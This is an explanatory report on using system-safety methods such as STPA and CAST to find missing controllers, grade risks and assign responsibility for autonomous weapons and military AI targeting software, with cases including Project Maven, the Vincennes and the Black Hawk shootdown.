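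The glass box supplies feedback, one of the four conditions, but does not establish who the monitor is or what the monitor may do. Verdiesen suggests that weapons reviewers should act on the findings and meet more often than they do for other weapons, but this review comes after deployment. During deployment, an outside monitor is unlikely to stop a dive that lasts 15 seconds. Giving the monitor the power to suspend the weapon from one day to the next would be more realistic. The monitor would also need records from a munition that flies through jamming and destroys itself along with any recorder on board.

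Verdiesen calls this use of the glass box a first attempt that needs validation. The thesis draws on three interviews with experts, including drone operators, but no armed force has yet shown that the method catches errors in the field. Even without such evidence, the nine blocks are useful as a list of places where a controller might be missing.

### Project Maven's change of use

Project Maven is a US military programme, begun in 2017, that first used machine learning to find objects in drone video. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that its operators experimented with the software and began to use it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a system approved for one use needs a new review when it is put to another. By early 2026, the US was using Maven, which included Anthropic's model Claude, in its war with Iran, according to press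 reports cited by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The constraint here is that nobody should use a system for a purpose its reviewers did not consider. Operators know when they have found a new use, but they have no authority to reopen an approval and little reason to want to. Reviewers have that authority, but they finished their work before operators began experimenting, so they won't learn of the new use unless somebody has the task of telling them.

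Maven is good evidence that a system's purpose can change without a redesign, but weaker evidence of a missing controller, because Assaad and Dorsey do not say whether anyone reviewed the targeting use. An analyst would have to find out which post had the duty to order a new review, and when its holder last ordered one. If no post had that duty, the approval for the next system could assign it to one and name an observable event that would trigger a review. For a video tool, that event might be the first time its output appears in a file proposing a target.

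### Software that only recommends

Maven also illustrates a gap in US policy. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. People who use such software must still obey the laws of war and their rules of engagement, but the software doesn't get the extra scrutiny that the directive requires for some weapons.

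*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares autonomous weapons with decision-support software across four phases of targeting: setting objectives, finding targets and choosing weapons, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase, while the software can be used in several. A false identification by the weapon can kill at once, whereas the same error by the software kills only if a person acts on it. That person is a safeguard when they have the time and information to disagree, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that people under pressure may become passive approvers.

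Even a completed legal review may miss this problem. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle have passed the review that international law requires for new weapons. They attribute the trouble less to the systems' design than to how the military used them, particularly the speed of targeting and the number of targets. A reviewer who examines software before its use therefore also needs to set a limit on the tempo of targeting, and someone has to enforce that limit.

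Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision-support systems. They propose that one person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement, that operators carefully review every target the software generates, that the systems keep readable logs, and that legal review be mandatory. Logs and legal review would add feedback and a check that may now be absent. Naming an accountable person would add a missing controller, but she could still be ineffective. However clearly the directive states her duty, she would not have time to review each target properly at 160 a shift.

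### Design choices and updates

Some missing tasks belong to the years before a weapon reaches anyone. A research group of the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, has published a lifecycle framework for autonomous systems in defence. As Assaad and Dorsey describe it, it has nine stages and five activities that recur throughout:

- evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns
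- transferring responsibility, accountability and knowledge
- training people and fitting the system to them
- testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining the system
- assessing risk

With nine stages and five activities, an analyst has 45 places to look for a responsible person. Assaad and Dorsey reduce the stages to four (planning, design, development and deployment), which leaves a more manageable 20 places, but "deployment" then covers everything from the first delivery to the last update. Verdiesen's nine blocks have the opposite weakness of grouping everything before a mission in one column.

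The altitude display on the USS Vincennes is a design-stage case. An engineer had proposed showing the rate of change, but the display left it out. Suppose an operator reads 9,000 feet, looks away to deal with the gunboats, and 45 seconds later reads 10,500. To learn that the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, he has to remember the first number, subtract it from the second and divide by the time. If he confuses the order of the readings, he gets the same rate with the opposite sign, and a departing airliner appears to be diving.

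In the audit, the crew count as ineffective controllers because they received poor feedback. It is more useful to examine the constraint one level up, which is that designers must show operators what they need to tell a threat from an airliner. The engineer saw the problem but could only make a suggestion, and Regan's Lieber Institute article does not explain who decided against it or why. Perhaps nobody had the duty to answer such proposals, in which case a controller was missing. Or somebody did have that duty and rejected this proposal because of cost or a crowded screen, in which case the controller was ineffective. An audit during design could have established which. Trainers could also have noticed the problem later by watching crews do the arithmetic in exercises, and reported it to the designers.

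Software updates raise a similar problem after delivery. A manufacturer can change how a weapon recognizes its targets but may never learn what the weapon has hit. Assaad and Dorsey note that commercial developers often correct errors with updates after release, which may be difficult in war. This is weak evidence that manufacturers update weapons without information from the battlefield, and it does not show how often they do. But there are strong reasons to expect it. Strike videos are usually secret, units have other priorities, and a contract that pays for deliveries may not mention reporting errors.

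For the infantry company, the procurement office could require the brigade to send back a sample of dive pictures each month, with a note of what each target turned out to be. The manufacturer would have to test every update on those pictures as well as its own. The sample should include aborted dives, because hits alone would show little about the civilians whom the operator spared. Someone in the army also has to accept or refuse each update and be able to restore the previous version.

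### The top layer in December 2026

Verdiesen's governance layer includes national policy and international law, and both were changing in late 2026.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. According to an article in Lawfare, the updated text sets out when a system with a certain degree of autonomy needs an extra formal review before development. It does not ban any type of weapon. Verdiesen describes the reviewers as a senior committee. Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 text exempted semi-autonomous weapons from certification, including those intended to kill people.

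Classification therefore matters a great deal, but it can be uncertain. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons, such as a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, fit several of the US definitions depending on their mode. An auditor should examine each mode separately and find out who may switch between them. Otherwise, a crew could move a weapon approved in a supervised mode into a more autonomous one by changing a setting.

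The 2012 directive also gave duties to a controller whose post was later abolished, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics. The Pentagon split the post's work between two new ones, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive was updated. The old text therefore still named a responsible official when nobody held the office, so an audit should start from the people now in post and work back to the documents.

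The 2023 text may change too. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says the Pentagon's definitions also need an update and that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress may add rules as well. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, though a panel's approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). An analyst should check which version of the 2023 text is in force before relying on any clause.

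The Pentagon has meanwhile been creating controllers. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. A larger change, the Autonomous Warfare Command, is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January. The command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo's signatories wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation.

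Such a command could fix one fault in the military version of Rasmussen's hierarchy, where development and operations are separate branches that may meet only at the ministry. The Pentagon wants to discuss acquisition powers for the command with Congress, so one headquarters might both buy drones and hear from the units that use them. Bringing buyer and user closer together would also make an independent check more important. According to the mission statement that Vincent quotes, the command is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The quoted passage contains no limit on whom the weapons may harm. More detailed orders may add one, and an auditor should look for it before assuming that the command will enforce such a limit.

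After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The new US command is scheduled to start work about a year before the text is due. Until governments adopt a text, the UN process provides a goal they partly agree on but has no power to enforce it.

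A binding treaty would still need feedback. States already have a duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Verdiesen lists nine countries with a review procedure, among them the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, but their procedures differ. Unless states share the results, other governments can't tell whether a review was thorough or took place at all. Verdiesen proposes an international standard for reviews, including how often to repeat them.

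Here too, decision-support software is handled separately from autonomous weapons. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 asked states for their views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: include decision-support systems in the talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for them, or give them no special treatment. They consider all three defensible and leave the choice to governments. The third would be the easiest to agree on, but it would leave national authorities as the only controllers of software like Maven.

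### Delay and confusion

Officials who need weapons quickly may see more controllers as the problem. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force called slow bureaucracy unacceptable against a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Guidance issued the following month aimed to reform the long approval processes for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Patriot's history supports the objection, because the Air Force effectively took the system out of operation when it required its specific approval for every launch.

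How much a controller slows the response to an attack depends on when it acts. A ship under missile fire does not have time for an extra approval. Comparing yesterday's strikes with the target list, or checking the weather against the test reports before a day's flying, causes no such delay. Both missing controllers in the infantry company's audit would make checks of this kind.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for time-critical defences and waivers for commanders. The exemptions address much of the complaint about delay, but it is less clear whether five seconds would achieve anything. The company's munition would satisfy the rule because its operator has eight seconds to decide, yet she would still have no margin for delay.

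Slower checks can also lead to deaths. If the enemy changes its jamming and the manufacturer produces an update in three days, a two-week test leaves soldiers without a working munition for 17 days instead of three. The army could let the soldiers use the update in open country while the full test continues, if a named officer has the authority to accept that risk.

Confusion is harder to avoid, because each added controller may need to coordinate with all the others. Five controllers form ten pairs, and a sixth raises the number to 15. People can misunderstand even a single document. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons. Giving a missing task to an existing post avoids some of this confusion. The brigade officer who sets search areas, for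 example, could also check for snow, though he would need the test reports and enough time.

The new task should then go through STPA like any other control action. If the brigade officer grounds the munition because of snow while the company is under rocket fire, he creates the third hazard on the list, an approved target still in action past the mission's deadline for stopping it. His instructions must therefore specify who may overrule him and on what evidence, and that decision should reach the reviewers who approved the munition.

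## Checking how far such an analysis can be trusted

Weapons reviewers usually have no part in making the analyses they receive. An analysis may have thorough-looking tables and still leave out the most important hazard. A reviewer can start by asking how much the findings depend on the method used and on who applied it. Researchers have tested both, mostly on ferries, cars and trains.

### Four methods applied to one shootdown

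One comparison does concern a military accident, the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown. In *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012) analysed it with AcciMap, STAMP, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) and the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). They judged the methods on eleven criteria and ranked EAST first. Stanton had helped develop EAST, and he and Rafferty had already published an EAST analysis of the same shootdown, so the ranking is not independent.

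The methods make an analyst record different things. This table applies each one's usual strengths and gaps to the facts of the case.

| Method | What it brings out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | How decisions at headquarters led, step by step, to the pilots' mistake | Checks that nobody made, unless the analyst thinks to look for them |
| HFACS | The pilots' errors, their poor recognition training and weak supervision | How one failing led to another |
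| STAMP | Who had to enforce each constraint, and what they lacked | How much people actually communicated |
| EAST | Who communicated with whom, and who knew what at each moment | Who had a duty to pass the information on |

HFACS sorts failings into four tiers, which the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook* lists as unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, the influence of supervisors and leaders, and the influence of the organization. The handbook's introduction calls human error the leading cause of the department's mishaps. Rasmussen would have asked how much of that finding reflects where investigators stopped looking for causes.

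Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, used EAST to count 41 acts of communication, 17 of them by radio, and to score everyone's contribution to the traffic. The Air Force headquarters scored 3.5 and the lead F-15 pilot about 1.9. The airborne commander, who could have stopped the attack, scored under 0.7, and the communications centre that never passed on the helicopters' destinations scored under 0.2. The STAMP analysis used a different method and identified the same two weak points, which is a good reason to believe they were real.

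Other EAST figures are harder to use. Rafferty and colleagues rated the team's coordination at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 3 and suggested that low coordination may have contributed to the shootdown. But 1.9 is close to the middle of the scale, and they had no score from routine flights to compare it with.

### Agreement between analysts

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. The two that used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between the two methods was only 8%. The first two figures each come from a single pair of studies, so they may reflect the analysts more than the methods. The 8% is more worrying for anyone who commissions just one analysis, although some of the gap may come from describing the same problem in different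 terms.

A larger experiment, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), involved 30 safety practitioners and researchers. After training, they analysed the 2018 collision in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, spending an hour on each method. They repeated the analyses four weeks later. The study compared each person's two attempts, then compared ten of the participants with one another. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and 0.8 counts as strong.

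| Comparison | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Different people (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 |

AcciMap's main weakness was the arrows between factors. When one participant placed a factor at a certain level, another typically agreed 57% of the time, but for arrows the figure was 27%. Since the arrows are the part of an AcciMap that explains the accident, a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind each important one.

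The score in the table is the Matthews correlation coefficient. If *H* is the number of items that both analysts include, *C* the number that neither includes, and *F* and *M* the numbers that only one or only the other includes, then

MCC = (*H*·*C* − *F*·*M*) / √[(*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)].

Suppose two analysts each draw 30 arrows out of 600 possible ones, and nine are the same. Then *H* = 9, *F* = *M* = 21 and *C* = 549, so MCC = (4,941 − 441) / (30 × 570) ≈ 0.26. Yet the analysts could report that they agreed on 93% of the possible arrows, because they both left out 549 of them. A reviewer who sees a high percentage of agreement should check whether it includes items that nobody chose.

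Participants received a list of contributing factors and a finished control structure, both of which a weapons analyst has to produce, so the experiment was easier than real work in that respect. But only two of the 30 rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high beforehand, and experienced analysts might agree more.

Analysts who agree with each other can also all be wrong. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' work with an expert analysis and found the results unsatisfactory for both AcciMap and CAST. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) tested three methods for identifying risks in advance: STPA, the broken-links version of EAST, and Net-HARMS. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate for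 all three methods, with no significant differences between them.

Using several analysts helps, within limits. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but their pooled results did much better. The 2023 experiment's report cautions that pooling unreliable analyses also increases the number of false alarms. This is usually acceptable before a weapon enters service, because engineers can discard a false alarm after a day's work but can't address a hazard that no one has mentioned.

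### STPA against older methods

Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts and works out how each could fail and what would follow. The *STPA Handbook* says comparisons have shown that STPA finds everything such methods find and more.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) got a different result. It applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system and compared the outcome with an earlier STPA of the same system. The FMEA listed 21 hazards, eight of which were missing from the STPA's list of 22. The STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for faulty communication between components, but the FMEA was just as good at finding software errors. Neither identified any human error, perhaps because the driver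 has little to do in that system. This is only one case, but it suggests that a reviewer should ask for an FMEA of the weapon's parts as well as an STPA.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested three techniques with 21 students. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group applied all three techniques to one system. One group analysed train doors, another anti-lock brakes and the third an aircraft's collision-warning system.

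| Technique | Share of all safety requirements written | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all the items to be found that were actually found. But the three figures add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of the total the groups wrote. Per minute, the STPA groups wrote only about 10% more than the FMEA groups. STPA's advantage over fault trees is clearer, although the experiment produced only nine group reports, all by students with two hours' training in each technique.

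A more practical test is whether an analysis would have prevented known failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but an army could run a stricter test by giving analysts the design of an old weapon without its accident record.

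The number of items in an STPA can grow exponentially, which makes it hard to finish (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). Analysts have therefore begun to use large language models to fill in the tables. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe how a model can cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or produce entries that nobody can trace to a prompt. Their tool creates a slot for every controller, control action and type of error so that the model cannot skip one, but the entries can still be wrong.

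The quality of the analysis also depends on which models the tool uses. Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on its own design to see whether it would recover their eight rules for governing such tools. It recovered all eight with a pair of strong models but only three with a weaker pair. A reviewer should ask which model drafted the analysis and which entries a person checked.

### Whether to use probabilities

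STPA does not rank dangers, so a minister with money for one repair cannot use it to find the greatest one. FMEA ranks them by score. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, the analyst rates severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three numbers. A rare catastrophe (5 × 1 × 3) then gets the same 15 points as a frequent fault with no impact (1 × 5 × 3), though few ministers would consider the two equally serious.

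Leveson devotes a section of her book to the limitations of probabilistic risk assessment, and the case against it is strong for organizations under pressure. Suppose three people check each target and each misses one wrong target in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one wrong target in a million. If all three are rushing during an offensive, they are likely to miss the same targets, and the true figure could be closer to one in 100. A design error is even harder to express as a failure rate, because the software can do what its specification requires every time, as it did at the English chemical reactor.

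Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think that regulators need graded risks all the same. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which builds up the size of a risk from four elements. For the infantry company's munition, these might be:

- **Hazard:** the size of the warhead and the software's tendency to confuse fire engines with rocket launchers
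- **Exposure:** the people and buildings within reach
- **Vulnerability:** residents who cannot leave or who receive no warning
- **Response:** the abort order, limits on the search area and outside audits

Assessors use these to judge how severe and how likely the harm is, then look up the risk in a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues offer this matrix as an illustration.

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
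|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The likelihood has to be given for a particular unit, such as one attack or one day, and the choice of unit can change the risk rating. Suppose a weapon has a 1% chance of causing major harm in each attack. Rated per attack, this falls in the first column and the risk is "low". If a unit makes 160 attacks in a shift and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such harm during the shift is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%, and the risk is "extreme". A manufacturer would prefer the per-attack rating to the per-shift rating that people living in the search area would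 want.

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may assign likelihoods subjectively, and they want the evidence for each likelihood to be rated too. Hitting the wrong target, judged unlikely on weak evidence, could then rank as high as an enemy attack on the software, judged more likely on strong evidence. This would give ministries a useful incentive to test by penalizing them when they don't.

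The last step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues suggest weighing the principle at stake against the benefit of the weapon:

*W* = (*I* × *w*<sub>1</sub>) / (*C* × *w*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *I* is how far the weapon interferes with a principle such as sparing civilians, *C* is the importance of the military interest, and *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A high result favours the principle. With equal weights, an interference of 4 and an importance of 2 give a result of 2. If officials raise the importance to 16, the result drops to 0.25. The formula gives no way to tell which figure is right, but officials must state one to use it. Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers. They would leave the thresholds to a forum of many interested parties, though they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to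 a global community.

The two approaches suit different decisions. STPA shows an official which constraints are needed and who must enforce them, so it helps with redesigning or restricting a weapon. A graded assessment helps with setting priorities and deciding which weapons to prohibit, but it can grade only the hazards on its list. So it makes sense to do the STPA first and then grade the scenarios it produces, using measurements where they exist. For example, the company could measure how often an abort order arrives in time, but it has no comparable way to measure the probability that its specification contains a mistake.

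### Objections from the nature of war

Safety engineers normally treat any death as a loss, but a weapon is often supposed to kill, so critics can fairly say that the analyst makes a moral choice before the analysis begins. The infantry company counted civilians and friendly troops, but left out enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, whom the law of war also protects. If the list included them, the analyst would have to ask what the munition does when a rocket launcher's crew stands beside it with raised hands. Blanchard and colleagues point to further harms, such as the effects of drones overhead in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where studies found children leaving school and more miscarriages. The best reply is that STPA has the analyst state the choice at the start, where others can dispute it and ask for a new analysis with a longer list, although the method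 doesn't help them decide who is right.

An enemy also tries to break the control loops, and changes tactics when a defence works. If the munition turns away whenever its camera detects people nearby, the enemy may park launchers beside a market or surround them with dummies. Analysts can add the enemy to the control structure as another controller, with its own goals and feedback, and ask what it would do after learning each safety constraint. Changing tactics are a bigger problem for probability estimates than for STPA, because a rate from last month's strikes is reliable only if the enemy behaves the same way next month, whereas analysts using STPA ask only whether an unsafe action is possible.

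Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve. An outsider who finds no controller at the ministry cannot tell whether the post is missing or classified. Reviewers with security clearance can look further, as Congress's auditors did after the Black Hawk shootdown, when they corrected the accident board's account of the identification codes. Such reviewers could also publish whether they saw evidence that each part of the control structure works, without revealing the evidence. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, so it matters who appoints them.

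A weapon that learns may behave in ways that nobody listed at the design stage. Blanchard and colleagues note that adapting to the battlefield can improve a weapon's performance while making it less predictable, but that its hardware and software still limit what it can do. An analyst can therefore list every action the munition is physically capable of, including those that training is supposed to prevent. If it can fly for an hour, the analyst should consider everywhere it could reach in that time. A separate safety filter can still enforce limits on range and flight time. The army can also forbid learning in the field and require a new analysis for each version.

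### Missing research on operators

Even a careful analyst has to guess at much of what operators will do. In *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025) screened 642 publications for research on what influences operators' decisions to deploy these weapons. None directly examined how operators in the field make that decision, and most were about governance, design and development.

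Shekh and colleagues identified gaps in five areas: organizational culture, training, the characteristics of the system, human factors and operational demands. For the infantry company, the analyst therefore has no published study of whether an operator launches more readily when her commander praises hits, or of how her judgement changes after ten hours on duty. Armed forces may have secret studies, and research exists on related systems such as Patriot. But an analyst who writes that the operator "will recognize unsuitable conditions" is making an assumption, and a reviewer should treat it as one until the army has tested it with its own crews.

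### A checklist for reviewers

1. Which version of the weapon does the analysis cover, in what kind of place and at what rate of attack?
2. Whose deaths count as losses, who is left out, and who agreed to the list?
3. Did a second team work independently on at least part of the analysis, and what did each team find that the other missed?
4. Has anyone examined the parts with FMEA or a similar method?
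5. What evidence supports the most important arrows and scenarios, and did a person check any entries drafted by software?
6. Which reaction times and error rates come from tests, and were the crews in those tests as busy and tired as real ones?
7. Does each probability refer to one attack, one day or a whole campaign, and how strong is the evidence for it?
8. What would an enemy do after reading the safety constraints?
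9. Which parts of the control structure are blank because of secrecy, and has an independent person with clearance seen them?
10. What event would make the analysis out of date, and whose job is it to notice?

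## Judging moral responsibility after the control analysis

Suppose that on a snowy morning one of the infantry company's munitions mistakes a fire engine with a raised ladder for a rocket launcher and kills four firefighters. A thorough CAST analysis finds that the test engineer's pictures were too similar to the training pictures, that the brigade officer had no information about who used the road, that the operator had no time to abort, and that nobody had the job of grounding the munition in snow. When the firefighters' families read the analysis and ask who is to blame, the analysts cannot use CAST to answer them.

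### Two senses of "responsibility"

The word "responsibility" appears throughout a CAST analysis, where it means a task that belongs to a controller. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, works through the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The entry for each controller begins with its "safety responsibilities". The crew's included taxiing safely to the intended runway, and the airport authority's included marking taxiway changes so that pilots would understand them.

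In ordinary speech, people responsible for a death have to answer for it, and they deserve blame if they have no good answer. The table shows how much the two senses of "responsible" differ in the case of the fire engine.

| Post | Task in the control analysis | What someone judging blame would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | Check that retrained software still recognizes targets | Should she have suspected that her pictures were too similar? |
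| Brigade officer | Set search areas that people cannot enter in the last 15 seconds | Did he ever ask who used the road? |
| Operator | Abort dives at the wrong target | Could anyone have done it in time? |
| Nobody | Keep the munition on the ground in snow | Who should have given someone this task? |

The philosopher Miller (2025) names these senses more exactly. Even a volcano can have causal responsibility, while institutional responsibility comes with a position and moral responsibility belongs only to people. Responsibility can also look forward, to what someone has to do, or backward, to what someone did or failed to do. The tasks in a CAST analysis are forward-looking and institutional, while the families are asking a backward-looking moral question. The two are connected because a person who had a duty and did not fulfill it is responsible for that failure. But Miller adds that a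 responsible person may not be blameworthy, for example if they have a good excuse.

### Why analysts set blame aside

The MIT slides call blame "the enemy of safety" and leave it to the courts. They warn especially that hindsight makes the right choice look much more obvious than it was. The Lexington pilots believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26. Nobody had told them that construction had changed the taxi route on their chart, and the two runways looked very similar from where the pilots stopped. The runway had no lights, but they thought lights were out all over the airport. A list of everything the crew should have done would not explain why two trained pilots did something else.

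Fear of punishment also keeps information from investigators. After the Black Hawk shootdown, both fighter pilots changed their accounts, and investigators could not tell whether memory or legal advice was the reason. Witnesses who expect no penalty have less reason to hide a mistake, including one that others are still making.

People also tend to blame the operator and look no further. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives an example from Leveson's work. In seven years of the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 American railway workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains by hand. Managers blamed workers' errors. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand, a change that blaming individual workers would not have brought about.

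These are good reasons for investigators to set blame aside while they work, but they do not show that nobody deserves it. The slides tell analysts to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, which helps them ask better questions. Because analysts start with this assumption, they cannot present it as a finding. If a CAST report does not blame a general, readers should not conclude that the general is blameless.

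Leaving blame to the courts also works only if a court takes the case. The family of a passenger killed in an airline crash can usually sue, but the family of a civilian killed by a foreign army may have no court to go to. The control analysis may then be the only inquiry into the death.

### When everyone did their job

The airport authority at Lexington had passed its last three inspections with full marks, and it relied on the regulator's guidelines to decide which signs it needed during construction. It still changed the taxiways with only minimal signs to inform pilots. If every office involved has a similar record, there may be nobody to blame for deaths that all of them helped to cause. This is known as the problem of many hands.

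Suppose five officials check every proposed target, and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, the share of wrong targets that gets past all five is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%. If work gets busier and all five let their miss rate rise to 50%, the share becomes 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or about 3.1%. That is nearly a hundred times the original share, although each official's miss rate rose only by a factor of 2.5.

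| Miss rates | Wrong targets that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All five at 20% | 3.2 |
| One at 50%, four at 20% | 8 |
| Four at 50%, one at 20% | 125 |
| All five at 50% | 312.5 |

The decline lets through about 309 more wrong targets per 10,000. Each official can argue that her lapse alone would have let through only 4.8 more, but five times 4.8 is only 24 of the 309. A critic can reply that any one official would have stopped 187.5 by staying at 20% while the others slipped, but five times that is about 938, three times the actual increase. An equal split of about 62 each adds up correctly, but it doesn't show how much blame each official deserves. An official who knew the others had slipped deserves more blame than one who had good reason to think they were still careful, because she could tell that her own check had become far more valuable.

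If each office's rules allow a miss rate of up to 50%, all five officials have met their duty. The person to question is then whoever approved the five separate standards without working out their combined effect.

STAMP's users have good reason to distrust the assumption of independence. Officials who share a picture, a deadline and a commander will tend to miss the same wrong targets. If one wrong target in ten comes with a picture so blurred that all five officials miss it, at least 1,000 in 10,000 get through, even if each official still misses only 20% overall. Most of the responsibility would then shift from the officials to whoever supplies the pictures. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a 2026 paper on MIT's STAMP website, argues that the most effective safety measures are ones other than redundancy, such as removing a hazard or shaping connectors so that nobody can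 wire them wrongly. Similarly, a rule against approving blurred pictures could stop more wrong targets than adding a sixth official.

### Missing tasks, drift and unlawful orders

Nobody had the task of checking for snow, so nobody failed to do it. If anyone is to blame for that gap, it is someone who should have created the task.

Drift is similar, because it often happens without a decision. In the unit with 160 targets a shift, no one ordered the crews to shorten their checks. But headquarters knew the number of targets and the length of a shift, so it could have worked out that the full checks no longer fitted. Miller holds people responsible for bad outcomes they should have known about, as well as those they knew about, and headquarters needed only multiplication to see the problem. It should therefore answer for the drift even though it didn't choose it. The case for holding people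 responsible is weaker when a habit builds up over many crews. The radar controllers over Iraq who kept helicopters on the wrong frequency had probably inherited the shortcut, and some may never have seen anyone follow the rule.

The control loop may work perfectly even when the order is unlawful. Suppose a brigade commander orders the company to attack soldiers who have surrendered. He has a clear goal, a munition that responds correctly to commands, an accurate picture of the soldiers and a correct understanding of what the munition will do. If the list of losses omits harm to surrendered soldiers, the analyst will have no basis in the STPA for objecting to the order. If the list includes it, the analyst will record an unsafe control action and look for missing information or a bad display to explain it, but will find neither. Analysts can recommend giving someone else the power to refuse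 such an order, but they still need the law or moral judgement to call it a crime.

### What is owed to victims

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) connects blame to victims' right to a remedy. Under command responsibility, commanders are responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them. The article argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility because developers, operators and the machine all contribute to the decision.

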